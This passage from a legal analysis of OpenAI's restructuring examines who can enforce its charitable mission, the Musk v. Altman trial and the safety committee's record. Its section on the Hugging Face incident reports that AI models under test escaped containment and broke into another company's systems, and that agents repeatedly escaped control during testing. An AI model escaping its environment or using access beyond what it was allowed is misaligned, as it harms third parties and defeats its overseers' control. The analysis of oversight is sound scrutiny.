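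Even then, the directors' wide discretion would make the case hard to win. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a failure to balance the three interests doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith if the directors had no conflict of interest. Companies commonly protect their directors from paying damages for less serious breaches, so the most a plaintiff could normally expect is an order to stop or reconsider a decision. Not For Private Gain (2025) told the attorneys general that no stockholder had enforced a public benefit corporation's mission in any reported case in more than a decade.

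Even a successful claim under section 367 wouldn't enforce the attorneys general's terms. The judge would ask how OpenAI Group's directors had balanced the three interests, and would have no reason to ask whether the Foundation had given California 21 days' notice of a merger. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the mission, so they have nothing to balance.

A stockholder might instead sue over the mission-only rule, because it is in the company's certificate. Section 367 limits only lawsuits about balancing, so the plaintiff could argue that owning one share is enough to sue. Courts haven't tested this argument against OpenAI Group. One weakness is that, in a derivative case, the stockholder would have to explain how releasing a profitable but risky product had harmed the company, when the people at risk were mostly outside it.

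The Foundation's ordinary shares let it use section 367 too. If it sold them all and kept only its Class N stock, it probably could no longer do so.

### Donors: Musk v. Altman

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. He sued in federal court in Oakland, California, in August 2024. He made 26 claims, and the most important was that his gifts had created a charitable trust. A donor can create one by giving money for a specific charitable purpose, which the recipient must respect. Musk said he had given on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. OpenAI said he had made ordinary gifts for its general purposes, and such gifts don't create a trust.

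Without a trust, Musk would have no standing (the legal right to bring a particular claim) to challenge the restructuring, as Fortune (2025) explained after an early hearing. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that she would probably block the restructuring if there was a trust. But in March 2025 she refused to block it before trial, because whether a trust existed was still "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In May she dismissed three claims Musk had brought on the charity's behalf, because he had no standing to represent it.

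In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Elon Musk had standing to enforce the charitable trust he alleged he had created. The current edition of the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of American trust law that courts often follow, allows people who set up a charitable trust to sue to enforce it, a change from earlier editions. OpenAI argued that California had never adopted the change. Gonzalez Rogers found that the state's courts regularly relied on the newer edition, and that in 2005 one of them had let a donor sue on the claim that UCLA had failed to properly fill a professorship in heart and chest surgery.

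OpenAI also objected that Musk's money had come through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds. The sponsor of such a fund legally owns the money, and the donor only advises on where to give it. Gonzalez Rogers thought this made no difference, since the sponsors had followed Musk's advice. According to the order on FindLaw, a ruling for OpenAI on this point would have made many charitable trusts harder to enforce.

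After that ruling, four claims against OpenAI were ready for trial: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud. Microsoft faced one claim, for helping with the alleged breach of trust. By the time the jury deliberated, the two fraud claims were gone, and the other three claims remained.

In January, Musk asked for more than $100 billion for himself. In April, three weeks before the trial, he asked for the money to go to the charity instead. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, supervise OpenAI's future deals and undo the October 2025 recapitalization. OpenAI replied that asking for money for the charity was another claim on the charity's behalf, a kind of claim the judge had already ruled out. It added that court supervision would displace the attorneys general.

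The trial lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyers questioned Brockman about 2017 notes in which he wrote that turning OpenAI into a for-profit company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jurors didn't get past the first question on the verdict form, so they never considered whether anyone had broken a trust.

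Musk had three years to sue on the trust claim from the time he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach, so he had to show that this time came no earlier than August 2021. For unjust enrichment he had two years. Musk said he understood what had happened only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion. But Altman had sent him the terms of the capped-profit company in August 2018, and OpenAI had announced it the following March. In September 2020, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", which is hard to reconcile with his account.

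The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. The claim against Microsoft also failed, Fortune (2026) reported. A hearing on remedies had just begun, with as much as $150 billion for the Foundation at stake, according to Michigan Public (2026). The verdict ended that hearing, and neither Musk nor the Foundation received anything.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, The Decoder (2026) reported in May. His chances look poor. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, the law professor Shubha Ghosh said that losers can rarely appeal such rulings, because the deadline is usually a clear rule. The unusual use of an advisory jury might help Musk somewhat. An advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, the law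 professor Shari Diamond said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). An appeal would therefore depend on the judge's own ruling, which she was to give in writing, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

The verdict settled very little about whether outsiders can enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose. It was about what Musk knew and when, so it wouldn't prevent a lawsuit by another donor or one over a new breach. If the Foundation gave up its Class N stock in 2028, for example, the time limit for challenging that decision would start then. The January ruling on standing would help a donor who sued, but it is one trial judge's view of California law, and OpenAI could challenge it again if the case continued.

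That donor would still have to prove that the gift came with a condition and that giving up control violated it. Most charitable donors attach no conditions. Musk also argued that a California statute lets a donor sue if a charity solicited the gift and then misused it, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026). That argument might help more donors, but the jury's answer on timing left it unresolved.

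The case also didn't test the attorneys general's conditions. Musk's lead trial lawyer told the judge in March that the attorneys general's role had "nothing to do with the issues in the case", which was hard to reconcile with asking her in April to undo the deal the attorneys general had reviewed. The lawsuit's remaining second phase covers competition, false advertising and OpenAI's counterclaims, and has little to do with the charity. The trial did make some useful evidence public, including Kolter's testimony about the safety committee.

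### Members of the public and campaign groups

Courts require a beneficiary who sues a charity to have a special interest in it, beyond the interest that everyone shares. Without this rule, anyone alive could sue the Foundation, because its beneficiaries are "all of humanity". The residents of a charitable nursing home might have a special interest if the trustees planned to close the home. A laboratory that the Foundation had promised a grant might have a claim to the grant, but it would have no more right than anyone else to challenge a merger.

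Campaign groups such as EyesOnOpenAI and Not For Private Gain have studied the restructuring more closely than almost anyone, but expertise and strong feelings don't give them standing either. They have to work mainly by persuading officials and obtaining documents. Bracy and Aguilar write that California's attorney general confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI when replying to their coalition's public records request.

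California lets a private party sue over a breach of charitable trust if the attorney general gives permission. This party, called a relator, sends the office a proposed complaint and explains why the case should go ahead. If the office agrees, the relator sues in the name of the people of California and normally pays for the case. The attorney general keeps control and can take over the case or drop it.

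This could help if an attorney general agreed with the campaigners but didn't have enough lawyers to take on OpenAI. It doesn't help when the attorney general opposes the lawsuit, which is when outsiders would most want to sue. An attorney general who is already investigating OpenAI might also refuse, to avoid two cases with different aims.

Delaware's corporation statute also mentions relators, but for lawsuits to revoke a corporation's charter, which would dissolve the corporation. Campaigners who want the Foundation to keep control of OpenAI Group would have little reason to seek that.

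### Could the public enforce the MOU?

Californians might argue that the MOU is a contract for their benefit, since Bonta signed it on behalf of the people of the state. California law lets outsiders enforce some contracts, and the state's Supreme Court set out three requirements in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019). The outsider must be likely to benefit from the contract, providing that benefit must have been a motivating purpose of the parties, and the outsider's lawsuit must fit the contract's aims and the parties' reasonable expectations.

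A member of the public could perhaps meet the first two, but the third looks nearly impossible to meet. The MOU's terms apply only to the parties, who can end it whenever they both agree, so they probably did not expect millions of other people to be able to enforce it.

California courts are also wary of such claims when one party is a government, because nearly every government contract is meant to benefit the public somehow. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), several companies had taken federal money in return for creating jobs for unemployed people in East Los Angeles, but didn't fulfill their contracts. The people who were supposed to get the jobs sued, and the California Supreme Court held that they couldn't enforce the contracts, even though they were a much smaller and more clearly defined group than the public is here.

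A claim under Delaware's Statement of No Objection would be weaker still, because the statement probably isn't a contract at all.

### Other states' attorneys general

An attorney general in New York or Texas has much weaker legal grounds to sue than Jennings or Bonta. The Foundation isn't incorporated in either state, and its control of OpenAI Group isn't a charitable asset located there. If the Foundation raised money from a state's residents, that state could regulate that fundraising, but this wouldn't give its attorney general authority over the Class N stock.

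States can still apply their consumer-protection laws to OpenAI Group when it sells ChatGPT to their residents. They can also sue under federal antitrust law to stop a merger that would reduce competition. A state with no connection to the charity could therefore sue to block a rival's takeover of the company, although its case would be about competition, not the mission.

### Federal agencies

The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department would have more time than California to examine a takeover. In most large acquisitions, the parties must notify both agencies and wait 30 days before closing, or 15 days for a cash tender offer. The agencies can extend the wait by asking for more information. The notice rule covers large purchases of voting shares as well as mergers, so the agencies would normally learn of a tender offer that the Foundation probably wouldn't have to report to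 the attorneys general. But a buyer with no competing business could pass this review easily, even if it cared little about safety. If the buyer were foreign, the president could also block the deal on national security grounds.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates what companies tell investors. Bracy and Aguilar want it to pause OpenAI's listing, or attach conditions, until the company fully discloses the risks of its governance. The SEC can delay a listing if the disclosures are inadequate, and it can sue over misleading ones. But it can't require the Foundation to keep its Class N stock, or decide whether giving up the stock would be good for humanity. Bracy and Aguilar also point out that the agency has proposed requiring less disclosure from companies with higher valuations.

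After a listing, OpenAI Group would generally have to announce a merger agreement or a change of control within four business days. An attorney general who had received no notice would then find out, but only after the company had signed. Investors who lost money because OpenAI had misdescribed the Foundation's powers could also sue, but any damages would go to them, not to the charity.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can revoke the tax exemption of a charity that serves private interests, and it can tax insiders who receive more from a charity than they give in return. If the Foundation surrendered control for nothing and its own directors profited, the IRS might investigate. But it couldn't restore the Foundation's control, and revoking the exemption would mainly hurt the charity. Members of the public can complain to the IRS but usually can't make it act. In *Allen v. Wright* (1984),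 the US Supreme Court held that parents had no standing to sue over the agency's failure to deny tax exemptions to racially discriminatory private schools.

Tax law generally bars a private foundation, a type of charity with stricter rules, from holding more than 20% of a company's voting stock, counting its insiders' shares. If the IRS classified the OpenAI Foundation as one, the limit could force it to give up some of the voting power that the attorneys general required it to have.

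## November 2025 to December 2026: the conditions in use

By September 2026, almost a year after the recapitalization, the Foundation still held its Class N stock, and no known deal had required its consent. OpenAI had many more occasions to apply the conditions on safety decisions and on the Foundation's board. Both sets of conditions had become controversial because OpenAI's models had broken into another company's computers and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

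### The Safety and Security Committee at work

Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, gave the fullest public account of its work in May 2026, as a witness in Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit. He testified that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain. At other times the committee delayed a model by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

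This is the best evidence so far that the committee can slow the company down. It's less clear that the attorneys general's conditions contributed to the delays. The charity's board defined the committee's powers in September 2024, and the campaigners found no details of when or why the committee asked for the two delays, so one or both may date from before the recapitalization. The length of the delays also matters, because OpenAI had little reason to object if they lasted only a few days.

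Kolter also spoke of *requesting* delays, although the MOU gives the committee an approval right, which it could simply withhold. His wording fits slightly better with the weaker arrangement, in which the company goes ahead unless the committee objects, but he may just have been polite.

The committee seems to have worked without its own staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them supervise OpenAI Group. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization, and in September it still had no chief executive. The people it announced work on grantmaking. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads its grants on AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen leads those on health and the life sciences.

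Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that OpenAI Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". The campaigners thought this showed how little OpenAI's leaders think about the Foundation's supervisory role. Taylor was answering a question about whether the Foundation employed safety researchers, so the remark alone is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the hiring.

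The MOU entitles the Foundation to staff and other help from OpenAI Group. Not For Private Gain rates this condition "potentially noncompliant". But if the committee has no staff because the Foundation's board never asked for any, OpenAI Group hasn't broken its promise, and the fault lies with the directors who are supposed to supervise the company.

The Foundation has also been slow to spend. In March it planned to give away at least $1 billion over the following year, about 0.5% of a stake that the campaigners value at close to $200 billion. A private foundation would have to spend about 5%, or $10 billion. The attorneys general's conditions set no minimum, so the slow spending doesn't violate them.

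### Three new directors

In July 2026, David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Both banks are large enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website. The Foundation then had ten directors, all of whom except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

They also let the other stockholders remove three company directors in a year, up from two. With enough votes, those stockholders could now remove the whole board in just over two years instead of just over three.

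On 9 September, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board but not the company's. He is an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI and later advised the US government. He joined seven weeks before the deadline for the Foundation to have a second director who was not on the company's board.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a website on which campaigners graded OpenAI's first year under the MOU, calls this the "bare minimum" and suggests it may be a public relations move. OpenAI was under pressure, since Bonta had announced an investigation only days before. But the motive doesn't matter much, because Not For Private Gain had asked for an independent director with expertise in the Foundation's safety role, and Christiano has it.

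A better technical objection, which the *Report Card* doesn't make, is that California's terms called for someone who was already on the Foundation's board in October 2025, and Christiano wasn't. According to the *Report Card*, every director except him and Kolter still sits on both boards, so the condition, read literally, is unmet. A strict attorney general could ask one of the 2025 directors to leave the company's board, which would give the Foundation three directors who aren't also on that board. Neither attorney general is known to have asked. They may well feel that adding a newcomer with Christiano's background serves the purpose better than having an existing director leave the company's board.

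The Foundation's board now has 11 members. If it decides by majority vote, Kolter and Christiano need the votes of four of the nine directors who also serve the company. The MOU guarantees a place at the company's board meetings to the committee's chair, but not to the second director, so Christiano may depend on Kolter or OpenAI Group to tell him what happens there.

### Cerebras and the letters to Bonta

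Campaigners focused on the directors' outside investments for much of 2026. About two months after the MOU, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a maker of AI chips. The *Report Card* says that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo, who sits on both boards, all held shares in Cerebras. It also says that Altman owns stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI, and that Taylor is chief executive of Sierra, an OpenAI partner.

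EyesOnOpenAI told Bonta that the Cerebras holdings were "evidence of self-dealing", ArcaMax reported. The coalition argued that the holdings triggered OpenAI's disclosure policy and section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which governs charities' deals when a director has a material financial interest in them.

The reference to section 5233 is the weaker part of the argument, because the section is written for charities formed in California and the buyer of the chips was presumably the business rather than the Foundation. The disclosure policy is more promising, because the MOU requires OpenAI to have a robust policy on conflicts of interest. Owning shares in a supplier isn't misconduct in itself, so the argument depends on whether Altman and D'Angelo disclosed their shares and stayed out of the decision.

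The contract also shows how narrow the Foundation's vetoes are. OpenAI could commit $20 billion to a company partly owned by its own leaders without the Foundation's written consent, because the veto covers only sales of material assets and this was a purchase. The attorneys general had no right to advance notice either.

As the listing approached, the coalition asked Bonta to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance and its record under the MOU protected the charity's assets from such conflicts. Teri Olle, whose organisation belongs to the coalition, said in an Economic Security Project press release that Bonta should "revisit his agreement with OpenAI". Bonta can't rewrite the MOU alone, but he has some of the leverage he had in 2025 because OpenAI would have to warn investors about a serious dispute with the state.

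### The confidential filing of June 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI revealed that it had confidentially filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to sell shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* cited reports of an expected valuation of up to $1 trillion. Five days after OpenAI's disclosure, news broke that 42 state attorneys general had subpoenaed the company over matters such as advertising, data practices and the treatment of minors. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the listing as reportedly planned for 2027 or sooner.

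The June filing was a private draft, so it gave the public no information about the Class N stock. The SEC lets a company submit a draft privately, but the company must publish it at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. The published version must describe the rights of each class of stock and the main risks to investors. It normally includes the certificate of incorporation that will apply after the listing, and it would probably include the company's most important contracts. The contract behind the safety committee's approval right, which OpenAI has kept private, could become public that way.

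Leaders of EyesOnOpenAI want the SEC to delay the listing until OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks. Ten state attorneys general have separately asked the agency to examine Altman's business dealings before the offering, according to the *Report Card*. Either request could force OpenAI to explain the Foundation's powers but would not change them.

### What the committee could have done about Hugging Face

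In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had earlier chances to stop the tests. According to Not For Private Gain, they connected suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". An internal server crashed on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI took about a week after the break-in to realise that its own models were responsible.

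The campaigners don't know whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said only that the committee will oversee the investigation of the incident. That oversight is useful, but the attorneys general wanted a committee that could prevent harm.

The committee had the authority to get involved sooner, because its remit covers "model development and deployment", which includes testing. But the known examples of its work all concern delaying a model's release, and here an unreleased OpenAI model caused the harm. A committee that mainly reviews finished models will miss this kind of problem unless the company reports accidents to it as they happen. The MOU gives Kolter a right to the safety information that the company's board receives, but that right wouldn't have helped him if staff never told the board about the events of 27 June.

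The mission-only rule is similarly limited because it governs what directors may consider. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule, on the grounds that the incident casts doubt on whether the company puts safety first. That's a reasonable worry, but it isn't strong evidence of a breach, since the people who let the tests continue appear to have been employees rather than directors. To prove a breach, an attorney general would need something like board minutes in which the directors weighed the cost of pausing against the stockholders' interests. Poor supervision alone doesn't break the rule, even if the attorneys general hoped the rule would prevent it.

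OpenAI's written safety policy hadn't been updated to reflect the conditions either. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe enough to release, dates from April 2025. It doesn't mention that the committee belongs to the Foundation or that the committee can demand safeguards and halt a release. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European AI laws. OpenAI can be penalized under California's AI safety law, SB 53, for failing to follow that document. On 18 August OpenAI promised new safeguards and an updated Preparedness Framework, and said it was slowing its model training in the meantime. The campaigners gave it some credit but pointed out that the framework was supposed to be ready before a dangerous model was.

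### California's investigation and lawsuit

Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He announced a formal investigation in early September and served a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

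On 16 November, less than seven weeks after the subpoena, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of misleading and endangering the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested its models in secure environments under constant watch, while it ignored or missed signs that the models had already got out. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), he also alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for.

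Much of the complaint's introduction is about secrecy. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the gap may come from different ideas of what counts as an incident. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents. It answered his subpoenas with what he calls "a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigations.

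This complaint points to a limit in the MOU's information rights. OpenAI Group's senior staff could attend every quarterly meeting with Bonta's office without volunteering a list of 80 incidents, because the MOU requires them to meet but not to disclose everything. When Bonta wanted documents, he used a subpoena, which he could have done without the MOU.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices he describes and to remove the danger to the public. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices, return money it obtained improperly, and pay a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted one violation for each Californian misled by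 a safety claim, and a million people had been misled, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory had found. He told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office. OpenAI had also said in August that it was better isolating its test environments, restricting their internet access and adding monitoring.

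Pusateri has a point about the other laboratories, since Anthropic's and Meta's models have also got into outside systems during tests. But those companies hadn't promised two attorneys general that a charity's committee would oversee their safety work. The two accounts of cooperation are harder to reconcile, though OpenAI may have published a lot about the Hugging Face incident while withholding most of what Bonta asked for about the other incidents.

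### Why Bonta sued under consumer law

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance statute. It doesn't list breach of contract or breach of charitable trust, and the opening pages, which summarise the case, don't mention the MOU. Elizabeth Kim, who signed the MOU for Bonta, isn't among the lawyers named on the first page.

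Bonta could win on both of these claims even if the MOU had never existed, but the MOU could still serve as evidence. OpenAI made several promises about safety in it, and a broken promise can be evidence that a company's assurances were misleading.

Consumer law suits these facts better than the MOU does. It applies to OpenAI Group directly, carries financial penalties, and lets Bonta avoid arguing about how far a court should defer to the Foundation's directors. A claim under the MOU would have been awkward because its safety terms mostly settle who makes decisions and what they may consider. OpenAI could follow all of them and still run a badly secured test. Bonta's choice of claims therefore doesn't show that he considers the MOU weak or that he thinks OpenAI has complied with it.

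For the same reason, the lawsuit isn't evidence that the MOU works. A judge may decide the whole case without ruling on whether the MOU is binding or what its terms mean.

The MOU is most likely to come up in a dispute over the Foundation's role. Bonta treats the two defendants together as "OpenAI", but the Foundation could answer that it gives out grants and didn't test any models. Bonta would then have to show that the Foundation was responsible for the company's safety practices. The obvious evidence would be the MOU, in which the Foundation told him that it controls OpenAI Group and that its committee can approve or stop the company's actions on safety. If the Foundation argued that it was too removed from the business to be responsible, it would undermine the account of its role that persuaded Bonta not to oppose the recapitalization.

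Fining the Foundation would also move money into public funds from a charity whose assets Bonta's office is supposed to protect. An order to the Foundation would be more useful than a fine. If the parties settled, Bonta could ask for a court order with terms he didn't get in 2025, such as full-time staff for the safety committee or a duty to report serious incidents to it.

### Delaware's subpoena

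Delaware had taken a smaller step by the time Bonta sued. On 2 November, Baker reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, Jennings's department had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which demands information but doesn't accuse the company of breaking the law.

Jennings can investigate a company under consumer-protection law, or a Delaware charity on behalf of its beneficiaries. A consumer-protection investigation would look much like Bonta's. In a charity investigation, she could ask what the Foundation's directors knew before July, what they did about it and whether they had the staff to do more. Only a charity investigation would test the arrangement she approved in 2025. It would also suit Delaware better, since the state has far fewer of OpenAI's customers than California.

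Other investigators and plaintiffs are focusing on consumer protection. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to the *Report Card*. Public Citizen and three other groups sued five AI developers in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

### Which promises OpenAI has kept

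Not For Private Gain reviewed each condition in September 2026, before Christiano's appointment, and rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 of them.

| Rating | Number | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; Class N control; identical missions; publication of the OpenAI Charter; the committee's power to require safeguards |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Foundation directors' duties; charitable assets in California; the six vetoes; the committee's approval right; its chair's role; meetings with the attorneys general; 21-day notice; directors' training |
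| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule; staff and resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors at OpenAI Group |
| Uncertain | 1 | Governance guidelines, conflict policies and board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | A second Foundation-only director; the annual report on the mission |

The campaigners are among OpenAI's most careful critics, so their finding no clear breach counts in its favor. But "presumed compliant" mostly means that nothing public suggests otherwise. The campaigners could confirm compliance with only five of the 20, and four of those five required OpenAI to leave something as it was.

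OpenAI could have clarified much of this in its first annual report on progress toward the mission, but it had not published one by September. The MOU requires a public report "at least annually", so the natural deadline was 28 October 2026, although OpenAI could argue that a report on a full year has to come after the year ends. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain what counts as a safety decision, when the committee had intervened and what it had learned about the incidents before July. It also asked how OpenAI would carry out its promise to help a safety-conscious rival.

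The *Report Card* is harsher. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for the Foundation's control "but not the intent", which is about right for the board. Its section on safety is less reliable on the MOU. It criticises OpenAI for dropping safety from its mission, but Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since the restructuring. The *Report Card* seems to describe new wording in the charity's public statements, not in the legal documents that bind it. It also reports that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams over about two years, which is a fair reason to worry about the company, but no condition required OpenAI to keep those teams.

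Effective oversight is a more important test than correctly worded documents, because it is what the attorneys general spent a year negotiating for. Kolter's two delays and Christiano's appointment count in OpenAI's favour. But the committee appears to have no staff, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also serve the company, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the warning signs in June. Either it heard and showed poor judgment by letting the tests continue, or the company was making important safety decisions without it. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing what it told the committee and when.

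The first year provides almost no evidence about the terms on sales, mergers and changes of control. No notice under the 21-day clause is public, but one could have been given, because nobody has to publish such notices. The Foundation's first real decision about its Class N rights will probably be whether to approve the certificate that OpenAI's bankers want for the listing.
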